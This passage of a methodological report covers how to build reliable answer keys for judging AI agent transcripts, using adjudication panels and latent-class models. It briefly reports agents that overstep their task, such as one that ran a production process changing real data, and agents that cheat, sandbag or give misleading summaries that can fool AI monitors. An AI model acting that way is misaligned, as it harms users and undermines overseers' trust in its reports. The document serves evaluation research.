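*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the key.

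By that key, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of them, and a majority vote of the three found 88.1%. The specialists added the other 25 only after discussing the images, and they also removed 10 that the majority had called moderate or worse.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority vote found 83.8% of the 210 cases. A combined vote of all six doctors found 178 cases (84.8%), fewer than a vote of the three specialists alone. The comparison favors the specialists because they also decided the consensus, but it shows that adding less specialized graders to a vote can make it miss more cases.

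A specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. A dust spot appears in many photographs from the same camera, so it can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of an AI grader against both keys. The figures are AUCs for moderate or worse disease.

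| AI grader | Key from specialists' vote | Key from specialists' discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model, sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two earlier versions scored lower against the key from the discussion than against the key from the vote, while the final version scored the same, so the measured improvement grew from 0.034 to 0.044. The earlier versions may have missed the same small lesions as the voters, and the first key would have counted those answers as correct. The final version may also have had an advantage, because the researchers chose its settings using 3,737 other images that specialists had graded by consensus.

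The study has no independent record of which eyes were diseased. The specialists discussed only the images on which they disagreed. A case that all three missed therefore counts as healthy in every figure above, which probably makes the 88.1% too high.

### Whether another panel would agree

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists. Members judged alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between single readers from each panel, and between the panels under three ways of combining their members' answers.

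| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any member says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting helped with every finding, but discussion was clearly better than voting for only two. Fractures are hard to spot but easy to confirm, so when one radiologist pointed out a fracture, the others usually accepted it. Radiologists also have to decide how much fluid in the lungs counts as a finding, and even after discussion the panels often used different thresholds. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the panels discussed the same image and reached opposite verdicts.

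If one panel member finds a script that loads the test answers, that should be enough to reopen the item. But counting every single-member flag as a positive without confirming it would be a mistake. If three members each have a specificity of 99% and err independently, that rule lowers the panel's specificity to 97%, and false alarms would far outnumber real cases of a rare behavior.

### Whether dominant members decide

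The three experts in the memory-clinic study agreed on 52% of their answers before discussion and 94% after it, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. Some of the agreement came from a scoring rule that let a mixed diagnosis count as either of its two parts. One expert thought the members contributed unequally to the discussion, though none felt unable to speak.

Members of health guidance committees have similar complaints. In the interviews for *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health*, comments about unequal contributions were twice as common as comments about equal ones. Committee chairs were more likely to think that everyone contributed equally. This is evidence that members perceive unequal influence, but it doesn't establish that dominant members change verdicts, or that they make them worse, since the most talkative member may also be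 the best informed.

Hiding panelists' identities and having them comment in writing is a precaution that takes little effort, though Duggan and colleagues did not test it against open discussion. Panels probably lose little by not meeting in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that remote panels agreed closely with an in-person procedure, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, a European assessment of ways to kill pathogens in animal protein, describes another useful procedure, in which the experts whose estimates differed most from the others explained their reasoning, and then everyone could revise. The organizers asked for the judgment of a "rational impartial observer" and told the experts not to average their views or defer to a colleague.

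Showing an adjudicator how earlier judges voted can also change the verdict. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 217 medical cases whose urgency was unclear, and the model changed its label in 70 of them when it saw how physicians had split. Even then, it departed from the physicians' most common answer in 77 of the 165 cases that had one. Human panel members may be more inclined to follow a majority, so the evaluator should hide the split until they have answered.

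### Written reasons and undecidable items

Members should give a short written reason for each verdict and cite the line of the transcript or the rule that supports it. If a member changes an answer during discussion, they should explain what changed their mind, and being outvoted should not count as a reason because it is not evidence about the item. A structured form can also save time. The remote eye panels settled cases in fewer rounds when they graded specific features of the image along with overall severity.

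Some items will remain undecidable, and if the panel has to answer yes or no, the key will not show which ones they are. Members should be able to record either that the evidence is missing or that several answers are defensible, so that the evaluator can treat the two cases differently, as described earlier.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used such a rule for questions about cancer patients' records. A senior specialist settled disagreements between two annotators, and the researchers excluded any question that both annotators, or the specialist, declined to answer. Exclusion is reasonable if the evaluator reports how much it could change the score. Suppose a panel finds 25 of 500 items undecidable for lack of evidence, and the assessor agrees with it on 440 of the other 475. The measured score is 92.6%, but it could have been anywhere from 88% to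 93% if the panel had settled all 500 items.

### Human labels for tau2-bench

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) built a human answer key for tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated customer requests and can change a company's database. Im and a colleague at the same company labeled 120 episodes, answering three yes/no questions about each: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged.

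The annotators saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript and a record of every change to the data. They did not see which model was acting, whether any safeguards were on, the verdicts of the four automatic evaluators under test, or the benchmark's own answer. That answer might have helped the annotators, but two of the evaluators used information from it, so showing it would have favored those two.

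In the first round, the annotators agreed on the request question in 84% of episodes, the data question in 75% and the policy question in 65%. As planned in advance, they met once to clarify the policy question. They decided that an episode complied if its final state did, even if the agent had first made a mistake and corrected it. They then relabeled that question separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

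The same two people then met to settle the remaining 80 disputed labels, which affected 62 episodes. They wrote down a reason for each decision and kept the original labels. They were allowed to leave items unresolved but never did. During the meeting they also added a rule about customers who leave after confirming a request, and applied it to all seven affected episodes.

The procedure is unusually well documented, but Im designed the study and no third person helped decide the labels. Nobody rechecked the labels on which the two agreed. If they were equally accurate and made errors independently, 74% agreement on the policy question would mean that each was right about 85% of the time and that they shared a wrong answer on about 3 of the 120 episodes. But they had just agreed on how to read the question, so they could have shared more wrong answers than that.

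Im checked how much the settled disputes mattered by leaving them out. The ranking of the four evaluators stayed the same on the request, the data and the overall result, but changed on the policy question, so Im does not rank them there. Anyone with a panel-made key can repeat this test.

### Severity labels from a panel of AI models

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used AI models to make the key. Apollo planted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions in 2,904 transcripts of coding agents and asked 16 models to rate the severity of each failure from 1 to 10. The key came from a separate process in which several models scored, reviewed and corrected each rating.

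The models that made the key had information about the specific failure, while the models under test had only the type of failure to look for. Extra evidence gives a human panel the same advantage, which settles whether a failure is present but not how serious it is. In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed real data. The key's severity score was 8, Apollo's staff thought a 7 or 8 was justifiable, and the models that Apollo names gave scores from 2 to 7.

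Apollo adjusted the process until it matched the staff's intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Even if those 100 were a fresh random sample, the true rate of mismatches could be about 5%. If the staff used the same cases to make the adjustments, the 99% figure is too favorable. Apollo warns that the setup is circular, because a model scores well when it agrees with other models, whether or not they are right. It advises readers to treat the results as relative.

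The study also suggests that a panel of models should include models from different companies. Averaging the ratings of different models worked better than running one model several times, and all the best combinations included models from more than one company. The errors of Claude models were strongly correlated with each other, as were those of two GPT models. Mistakes in the key could cause some of that correlation by making several models look wrong on the same item, but they wouldn't easily explain why it was strongest within model families.

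### Signs that a panel is failing

The best way to test a panel is to include anchor items, whose answers the evaluator knows without relying on human judgment, for example because someone planted a flaw in them. Panel members should not be able to tell these items from the others. Three independent members who are each right 90% of the time should agree unanimously in their initial votes on 73% of items. If they agree far more often, they may be more accurate than 90%, or they may share a blind spot. The anchor items help distinguish the two, because members would be expected to all miss the same ones only if they share a blind spot.

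A second panel can judge a sample of the same items to check the first panel's reliability. Two panels that are each right 97.2% of the time, with independent errors, should agree on 94.6% of items. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* had both of its three-member panels assess the same 20 patients. Twenty items are enough to expose a very unreliable panel but not a moderately unreliable one. If there is no second panel, the first can judge some items again without seeing its earlier verdicts.

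Agreement that rises over time is harder to interpret. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two junior eye doctors reached a kappa of 0.91 after eight meetings, with a senior specialist resolving their disagreements each week. The junior doctors may have either become more accurate or learned the specialist's habits.

The records can reveal other problems:

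- One member nearly always prevails when the other two disagree with that person, and the written reasons cite no new evidence.
- Members can guess which answer came from the assessor more often than chance would allow.
- The panel changes a rule halfway through and does not go back to the items it has already judged.
- Members often write that they are unsure, but the panel never calls an item undecidable.

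### What 500 items would cost

In the memory-clinic study, an expert took 6 minutes and 6 seconds on average to judge a case alone, and the panel took 8 minutes and 38 seconds to discuss a disputed one. Long agent transcripts would take longer, perhaps 30 minutes to read and 15 to discuss. If three independent members are each right on 90% of yes/no items, they would disagree on 27% of the 500 items and need to discuss those 135.

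A cheaper design has the third member read only the items on which the first two differ, since a third vote cannot change the majority on a yes/no item when the first two agree. At the same accuracy, the first two differ on 18% of items, or 90. The table includes a facilitator's time during discussions and assumes $100 an hour for everyone.

| Design | Short cases | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
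| All three members read all 500 | 230 hours, $23,000 | 885 hours, $88,500 |
| Third member reads only the splits | 163 hours, $16,300 | 635 hours, $63,500 |

The cheaper design has fewer chances to catch an error. When the first two members make the same mistake, the third doesn't judge the item and the panel doesn't discuss it. For behavior that is easy to miss, having the third member read every item is probably worth the money. Neither figure includes writing the rules, preparing the evidence or running a second panel. A second panel that judged 50 of the items would add roughly 10%.

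AI models are far cheaper. The three-model combination that Apollo Research recommends for covering different companies' models cost $0.89 per transcript, or about $445 for 500. An evaluator could use such a combination to choose which agreed items to examine more closely, then spend the human hours on those and the disputed items.

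## Estimating accuracy without a trusted key: latent-class models

An adjudication panel can cost more than $60,000 for 500 long transcripts, and its members may still share the original labelers' blind spots. A latent-class model is much cheaper and needs no trusted key. It treats the truth about each item as unobserved, or "latent", and estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The evaluator often already has the answers needed to fit the model. But the estimates depend on an assumption about shared errors, and the evaluator often can't test that assumption from the answers alone.

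### How agreement reveals accuracy

Two judges who make independent errors can agree very often only if both are usually right. Take yes/no items, and assume for now that errors are symmetric, meaning that each judge is equally accurate on true positives and true negatives. The earlier formula for the measured score then gives the agreement between two judges with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂:

agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

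For each judge, let *b* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. For each pair, let *c* = 2 × agreement − 1. The equation then becomes

*c*₁₂ = *b*₁ × *b*₂

A single agreement rate doesn't determine either labeler's accuracy. If two labelers agree on 68% of items, *c* is 0.36. Each could be right 80% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), or one could be right 95% of the time and the other 70% (0.9 × 0.4).

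A third judge settles the question. Suppose each labeler also agrees with an AI assessor on 77% of items, so that *c* is 0.54 for both of those pairs. Multiplying these two values and dividing by the labelers' own *c* leaves only the assessor's *b*, squared:

*b* = √(0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36) = 0.9

The assessor's accuracy is therefore 95%. Each labeler has a *b* of 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. Scored against either labeler, this assessor would get only 77%. The calculation recovers its true accuracy without anyone knowing the right answer to any item.

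The same agreement rates would result if all three *b* values were negative, with accuracies of 20%, 20% and 5%. The evaluator has to rule this out by assuming that the judges do better than chance. Sampling error also makes the assessor's estimated accuracy uncertain, by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 items and about 7 points with 200. With 200 items, the estimate can come out above 100%.

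### The Dawid–Skene model

Most judges don't have symmetric errors. A labeler who skims transcripts, for example, will miss a lot of cheating but raise few false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a model that allows for asymmetric errors and works with any number of possible answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for medical records, and in one of their examples five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

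Dawid and Skene's model has a table for each judge, listing the probability of each answer for each possible truth. For yes/no items, the table is equivalent to the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The tables and the prevalence of each true answer are all unknown. Dawid and Skene assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer.

If the evaluator knew the truth about each item, estimating the error rates would be a matter of counting. If the evaluator knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each possible truth. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations:

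1. Give each item a provisional probability of being positive, such as 1 if most judges said yes and 0 if most said no.
2. Estimate the prevalence as the average of these probabilities. To get a judge's sensitivity, add up the probabilities of the items that the judge called positive, and divide by the total for all items. Find the specificity in the same way, using the probabilities of being negative.
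3. Use the new rates to recalculate each item's probability of being positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let *π* be the prevalence, *S* the probability that a true positive would get this particular set of answers, and *F* the probability that a true negative would. The item's new probability is

*p* = *πS* / (*πS* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Conditional independence makes *S* and *F* easy to calculate, because each is just the product of the individual judges' probabilities.

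*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied a model of this kind to chest X-rays of 1,692 workers in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers separately recorded whether each man had pleural thickening (thickening of the membrane around the lungs). The table shows the probability that a man in each group had it, first after one pass through step 3, starting from the majority vote, and then using the paper's final estimates.

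| Readers who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability after one pass | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | No | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 only | 23 | No | 10% | 27% |
| 2 only | 59 | No | 2% | 6% |
| 3 only | 21 | No | 10% | 27% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 98% | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | over 99% | over 99% |

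A report from reader 2 alone is weaker evidence because that reader's estimated false alarm rate is 3.5%, compared with about 1% for the others. The final probabilities add up to about 91 men with thickening, compared with 76 by majority vote. The readers' estimated sensitivities are 76.5%, 64.4% and 74.9%. Treating the majority vote as the truth would have given 85.5%, 75.0% and 84.2%, which are probably too high because each reader's vote helps decide the majority.

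These estimates are imprecise despite the large sample, because so few of the men had the condition. The 95% interval for reader 1's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 98%. An evaluator who applies the model to rare misbehavior will have the same problem.

Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", but it can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of its solutions is hard to characterize in general, and that missing answers make it less clear whether the data determine a single solution. Evaluators should therefore run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution that fits best.

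According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the model does better than a majority vote when judges have different patterns of error. The paper also describes an extension, GLAD, which gives each judge an ability *α* and each item an easiness *β*. A judge answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)), so as *β* approaches zero, every judge's chance of being right approaches 1/2. This is a reasonable description of items on which judges guess, but not of items that mislead most of them into the same wrong answer.

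### Too few judges to test the assumptions

A model is identifiable if only one set of values for its unknowns could produce the observed frequencies. This requires at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns. *R* judges can answer a yes/no item in 2^*R* possible combinations. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only 2^*R* − 1 are independent. The unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, plus the prevalence.

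| Judges | Independent frequencies | Unknowns | Spare frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 too few |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

With three judges, the seven unknowns can usually be adjusted to match all seven frequencies, whether or not the errors are independent, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. With Walter and Irwig's estimates, the model reproduces all eight counts in the X-ray table almost exactly. They note that the same counts could also arise if readers 1 and 3 share errors, in which case reader 2 may be better than the estimates suggest. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

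With four judges, the evaluator can use the six spare frequencies to test the model's fit. The test compares how often each combination of answers occurred with how often the model predicts it. A large difference shows that some assumption is wrong.

### Two judges and two sets of items

Often there are only two judges, the assessor and one labeler. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if both are applied to two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six frequencies to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the two tests make independent errors.

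Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study included 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. This agreement is reassuring but a little surprising, because Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests.

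An evaluator could use the same design with a labeler, an assessor and two sets of transcripts, one with much more cheating than the other. But it is hard to guarantee that the labeler and the assessor each have the same error rates on both sets. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, and that they generally don't carry over from one agent to another.

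Suppose the evaluator gets the high-cheating set by instructing agents to cheat, as METR did for sandbagging in MALT. Half of these runs contain cheating, and it is obvious enough that the labeler and the assessor each catch 95% of it. In the ordinary runs, 10% contain cheating, and each catches only 60% of it. Both wrongly flag 2% of clean runs, and their errors are independent within each set. The Hui–Walter equations then estimate that both have a sensitivity of 98% and that 3.6% of ordinary runs contain cheating. The model has as many parameters as the data have independent frequencies, so it fits perfectly and the fit can't reveal the error.

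### When two of three judges share errors

The same thing happens when judges share errors. Suppose two AI judges and one human labeler are each right on 80% of yes/no items. The human's errors are independent of the AIs' errors, so the human agrees with each AI 68% of the time. But the AIs tend to make the same mistakes and agree with each other 95% of the time.

*c* is 0.90 for the two AIs and 0.36 for each AI paired with the human. The earlier formula gives each AI a *b* of √(0.90 × 0.36 / 0.36), or 0.95, and the human a *b* of 0.36/0.95, or 0.38. The model's estimated accuracy is therefore 97% for each AI and 69% for the human. The model treats the AIs' agreement as evidence of accuracy and attributes nearly all the disagreements to human error.

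It can make the opposite mistake when two *labelers* tend to make the same errors and the assessor does not. Suppose the labelers are each 80% accurate and agree with each other 95% of the time, while a 95% accurate assessor agrees with each of them 77% of the time.

| Judges | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs with shared errors | 80% each | 97% each |
| Independent human labeler | 80% | 69% |
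| | | |
| Two labelers with shared errors | 80% each | 97% each |
| Independent AI assessor | 95% | 78% |

In the second case, the model's estimate of the assessor's accuracy is barely higher than the 77% the assessor would score against either labeler. So the method doesn't help in one of the cases where an evaluator most needs it.

The answer key the model infers is also unreliable. In the first case, that key uses the AIs' answer whenever they agree and the human's answer when they don't. It is correct on 81.5% of items, while the estimated accuracies imply 98%.

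Adding AI judges gives the model more observed frequencies than parameters, so its fit can be tested, but the test may still miss errors the judges share. Suppose every AI judge has learned the same rule of thumb, such as trusting the agent's final summary, that gives the right answer on 82% of items. Each AI follows the rule on 97% of items and departs from it at random on the rest. Each is then right on 80% of items, and any two agree on 95%, as before. Given the rule's answer on an item, the AIs' departures from it are independent of each other and of the human's answer. A latent-class model will therefore fit perfectly whether there are two such judges or a hundred. But the hidden variable it finds is the rule's answer, and the "accuracies" it estimates are rates of agreement with the rule.

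*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows AI judges' errors to be related in any way, because the judges share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods. From the answers alone, the evaluator can then find at most a range of possible values for each judge's accuracy. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs outside information about how reliable the judges are.

### How often AI judges share errors

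Measurements suggest that AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and the most common label served as the key.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation *φ* between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges err on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information:

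effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time rather than the expected 0.02%.

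Kohli also tried Dawid–Skene on the judges' answers, including their answers to RewardBench, a set of paired responses with a fixed right choice.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene never improved on the majority vote by more than a percentage point, and on MNLI it did worse. The last column isn't a practical alternative, because picking out the best judge requires a key.

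Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, and if several models give the same minority answer, that answer counts as a shared error. But this can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was worth only 2.7 effective votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench.

Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Apollo Research's severity ratings showed a clearer family pattern, so the benefit of mixing companies may depend on the task. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

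*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a similar result with a far larger panel. By the same formula, 32 AI judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the three language-inference tasks. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes when judging whether online comments were toxic.

The count depends on the panel's purpose. For reproducing how people's answers are divided, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most about 4 such labels. They had more success choosing judges carefully. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This made the panel's errors more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. However, they chose and scored the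 panels on the same items, so some of that gain could be luck.

Correlations of this size are enough to distort a latent-class model's accuracy estimates. If the two AIs in the invented example had an error correlation of 0.39, they would agree on about 80% of items. The model would then estimate their accuracy at 89% and the human's at 73%, although all three are 80% accurate.

### Modeling the shared errors

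One remedy is to drop conditional independence and model the shared errors, often by giving each item a hidden score that raises or lowers several judges' chances of being right together. The score might reflect how severe a patient's disease is or, for transcripts, how well an agent has hidden its cheating. This model needs spare frequencies to estimate the extra terms, so it requires at least four judges.

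*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated the effect of choosing the wrong structure. Each simulated dataset had 500 patients, half of them infected, and five tests. One test resembled a bacterial culture and erred independently of the others. The other four resembled blood tests for antibodies and could share errors among infected patients, uninfected patients, both or neither. Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of these four cases and analyzed every dataset with five models.

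When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients but the model assumed independence, it underestimated the specificity of the culture. As in the example with two AIs and a human, the underrated test was the one that did not share errors. The 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets, compared with 97% when the model accounted for the shared errors.

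Even so, wrongly assuming independence was better than treating the culture as perfect. The model that treated it as perfect produced intervals that never contained the blood tests' true specificity, because the culture detected only 65% of infections and the model counted any others the blood tests detected as false alarms. The gap between the two approaches would presumably be smaller with a more accurate key.

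Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that any exist. In their simulations, this reduced precision only slightly for most estimates, though the most general model failed to converge properly in 3% to 13% of datasets. The simulations favored the method because Keddie and colleagues knew which tests could share errors, and the correct model was always among the five models.

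With real data, nobody knows the right model structure, and the choice of structure can change the estimates. Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients from Thailand. They assumed in every model that culture never gives a false positive.

| Where the blood tests share errors | Culture sensitivity | Specificity of one blood test (IgG) |
|---|---|---|
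| Nowhere | 61% | 76% |
| Among infected patients | 60% | 74% |
| Among uninfected patients | 74% | 62% |
| Among both | 67% | 65% |

The last model predicted the data best, but the second and third did nearly as well. The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cites other studies in which models with different structures all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Checking fit can therefore rule out some structures without identifying the right one.

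Knowing how the tests work can narrow the choice of model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients at two French hospitals. Three of the tests detect the bacterium's antigens, so the researchers had reason to expect those three to share errors. They compared a model with independent errors, one in which all five tests share errors, and one in which only the antigen tests do.

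The independent model predicted that 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. The model with shared errors among all five tests predicted 42, and the one with shared errors among only the antigen tests predicted 40. Overall goodness-of-fit tests rejected the first two models but not the third. The third passed only narrowly, and two pairs of tests still showed some dependence it didn't explain. It estimates that the culture detects 82% of infections (95% interval 70% to 90%) and that two of the antigen tests have sensitivity and specificity above 97%. Both figures were lower for those two tests when the culture was the key.

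The data contained little information for choosing between models. All five tests agreed on 90% of the patients, and only 17 of the 32 possible sets of results occurred. Asselineau and colleagues ran the fit from 100 starting points to avoid settling on a poor solution. They cite a recommendation to use at least ten tests to tell dependence structures apart.

It is harder to predict which AI judges will share errors, as Kohli's results for model families show. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes terms for dependence between judges, which might come from a shared prompt or a shared weakness. The paper warns that earlier models, which arrange judges in a hierarchy of groups, can miss the most important correlations. But no dependence term can expose a rule that every AI judge follows. In the shared-rule example, the model with independent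 errors already fits perfectly, so adding dependence terms cannot improve the fit.

### Bringing in outside information

Information from outside the judges' answers can resolve that case. Suppose the evaluator knows from other work that the human labeler is right on 80% of items, so *b* is 0.6. Since the human agrees with each AI 68% of the time, each AI has a *b* of 0.36/0.6, or 0.6, and is also 80% accurate. If the AIs' errors were independent, they would then agree on 68% of items. They actually agree on 95%, which shows that they share errors.

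This is a version of the earlier correction with known error rates and has the same weakness. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the human is 90% accurate, the estimate for the AIs falls to 72.5%. Bayesian latent-class models are more flexible, because the evaluator can enter a range of plausible values for each judge instead of a single number. But when two explanations fit the answers equally well, the result depends largely on the chosen ranges. An evaluator should try several ranges and report how much the estimates change.

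Anchor items are more informative because they measure the judges directly. If 100 anchor items are typical of the rest, the two AIs in the example should both be wrong on 17 or 18 of them, compared with about 4 if their errors were independent. The anchor items should include clean items as well as planted flaws. Planted flaws, like the prompted examples in MALT, may be too easy to find.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) took a related approach, using Dawid–Skene to combine the answers of two AI classifiers. It set the starting values from 400 human-labeled items and assumed in advance that the classifiers were more often right than wrong. Some outside information like this is necessary with only two judges. But later rounds can move away from the starting values, so it is safer to hold the answers to the known items constant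 throughout. The 400 labels also came from people, so they aren't strictly anchor items, and any errors in them carry over.

Evaluators can also use judges that are likely to fail for different reasons. To detect whether an agent read the test answers, an evaluator might combine an AI that reads the transcript, a person who reruns the code and a program that checks the log of opened files. A misleading summary could fool the AI but would not affect the program. By contrast, when Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's effective votes fell slightly, to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that AI judges share training data and later training, so their errors need not follow the assumptions of classical methods.

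### What the inferred class represents

A latent-class model divides the items into the two groups that best explain the judges' answers, and the evaluator decides to call one of them "infected" or "unsafe". Even a well-fitted model contains no definition of what it is supposed to detect. Asselineau and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred group may correspond to a related but different condition, and that the method can look like a black box to doctors.

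They reply that the method makes sense when the condition is unambiguous and every test has an established connection to it. Campylobacter is a good example because the bacterium is either present or absent, and the tests detect the organism, its antigens or its DNA. Whether an agent opened a forbidden file is similarly clear, but judges asked whether a response is "safe" may be answering different questions.

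*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from seven AI safety judges on about 563,000 responses. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.23 on a scale like kappa's. Judges that look at whether the model complied differed systematically from those that sort responses into categories of harm. Kappa was 0.03 for one pair of judges and 0.67 for another. The paper describes the majority vote of the seven as a blend of different notions of harmfulness. A latent class fitted to the same verdicts would probably be a blend too, or it might mainly reflect whichever notion had the most judges. Using different kinds of judges makes shared errors less likely, but it also makes the judges more likely to be measuring different things.

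Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, interpret their model more modestly. Their AI judges choose the better of two answers, and the hidden variable stands for the panel's underlying consensus, not for correctness. They use it to find verdicts that people should check. Since a panel can be confidently wrong, they also measure how much the verdicts change when the two answers swap places or the instructions change. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the majority vote was wrong on 23% of items. It was wrong on 6% of the half their method ranked safest, and on 9% of the half ranked safest by Dawid–Skene's own uncertainty.

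Before calling the inferred class "the truth", an evaluator should check a random sample of items from each class, using anchor items where possible and an adjudication panel otherwise. If the AI judges all followed the rule that is right on 82% of items, about 18 of 100 sampled items would be in the wrong class.

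## Deciding who is right when the assessor and the labelers disagree

To correct the key, someone has to decide, item by item, whether the assessor or the labelers were right. An error rate for the whole key doesn't show which answers to change, but the error rates do give starting odds for each decision.

### The odds before anyone examines the item

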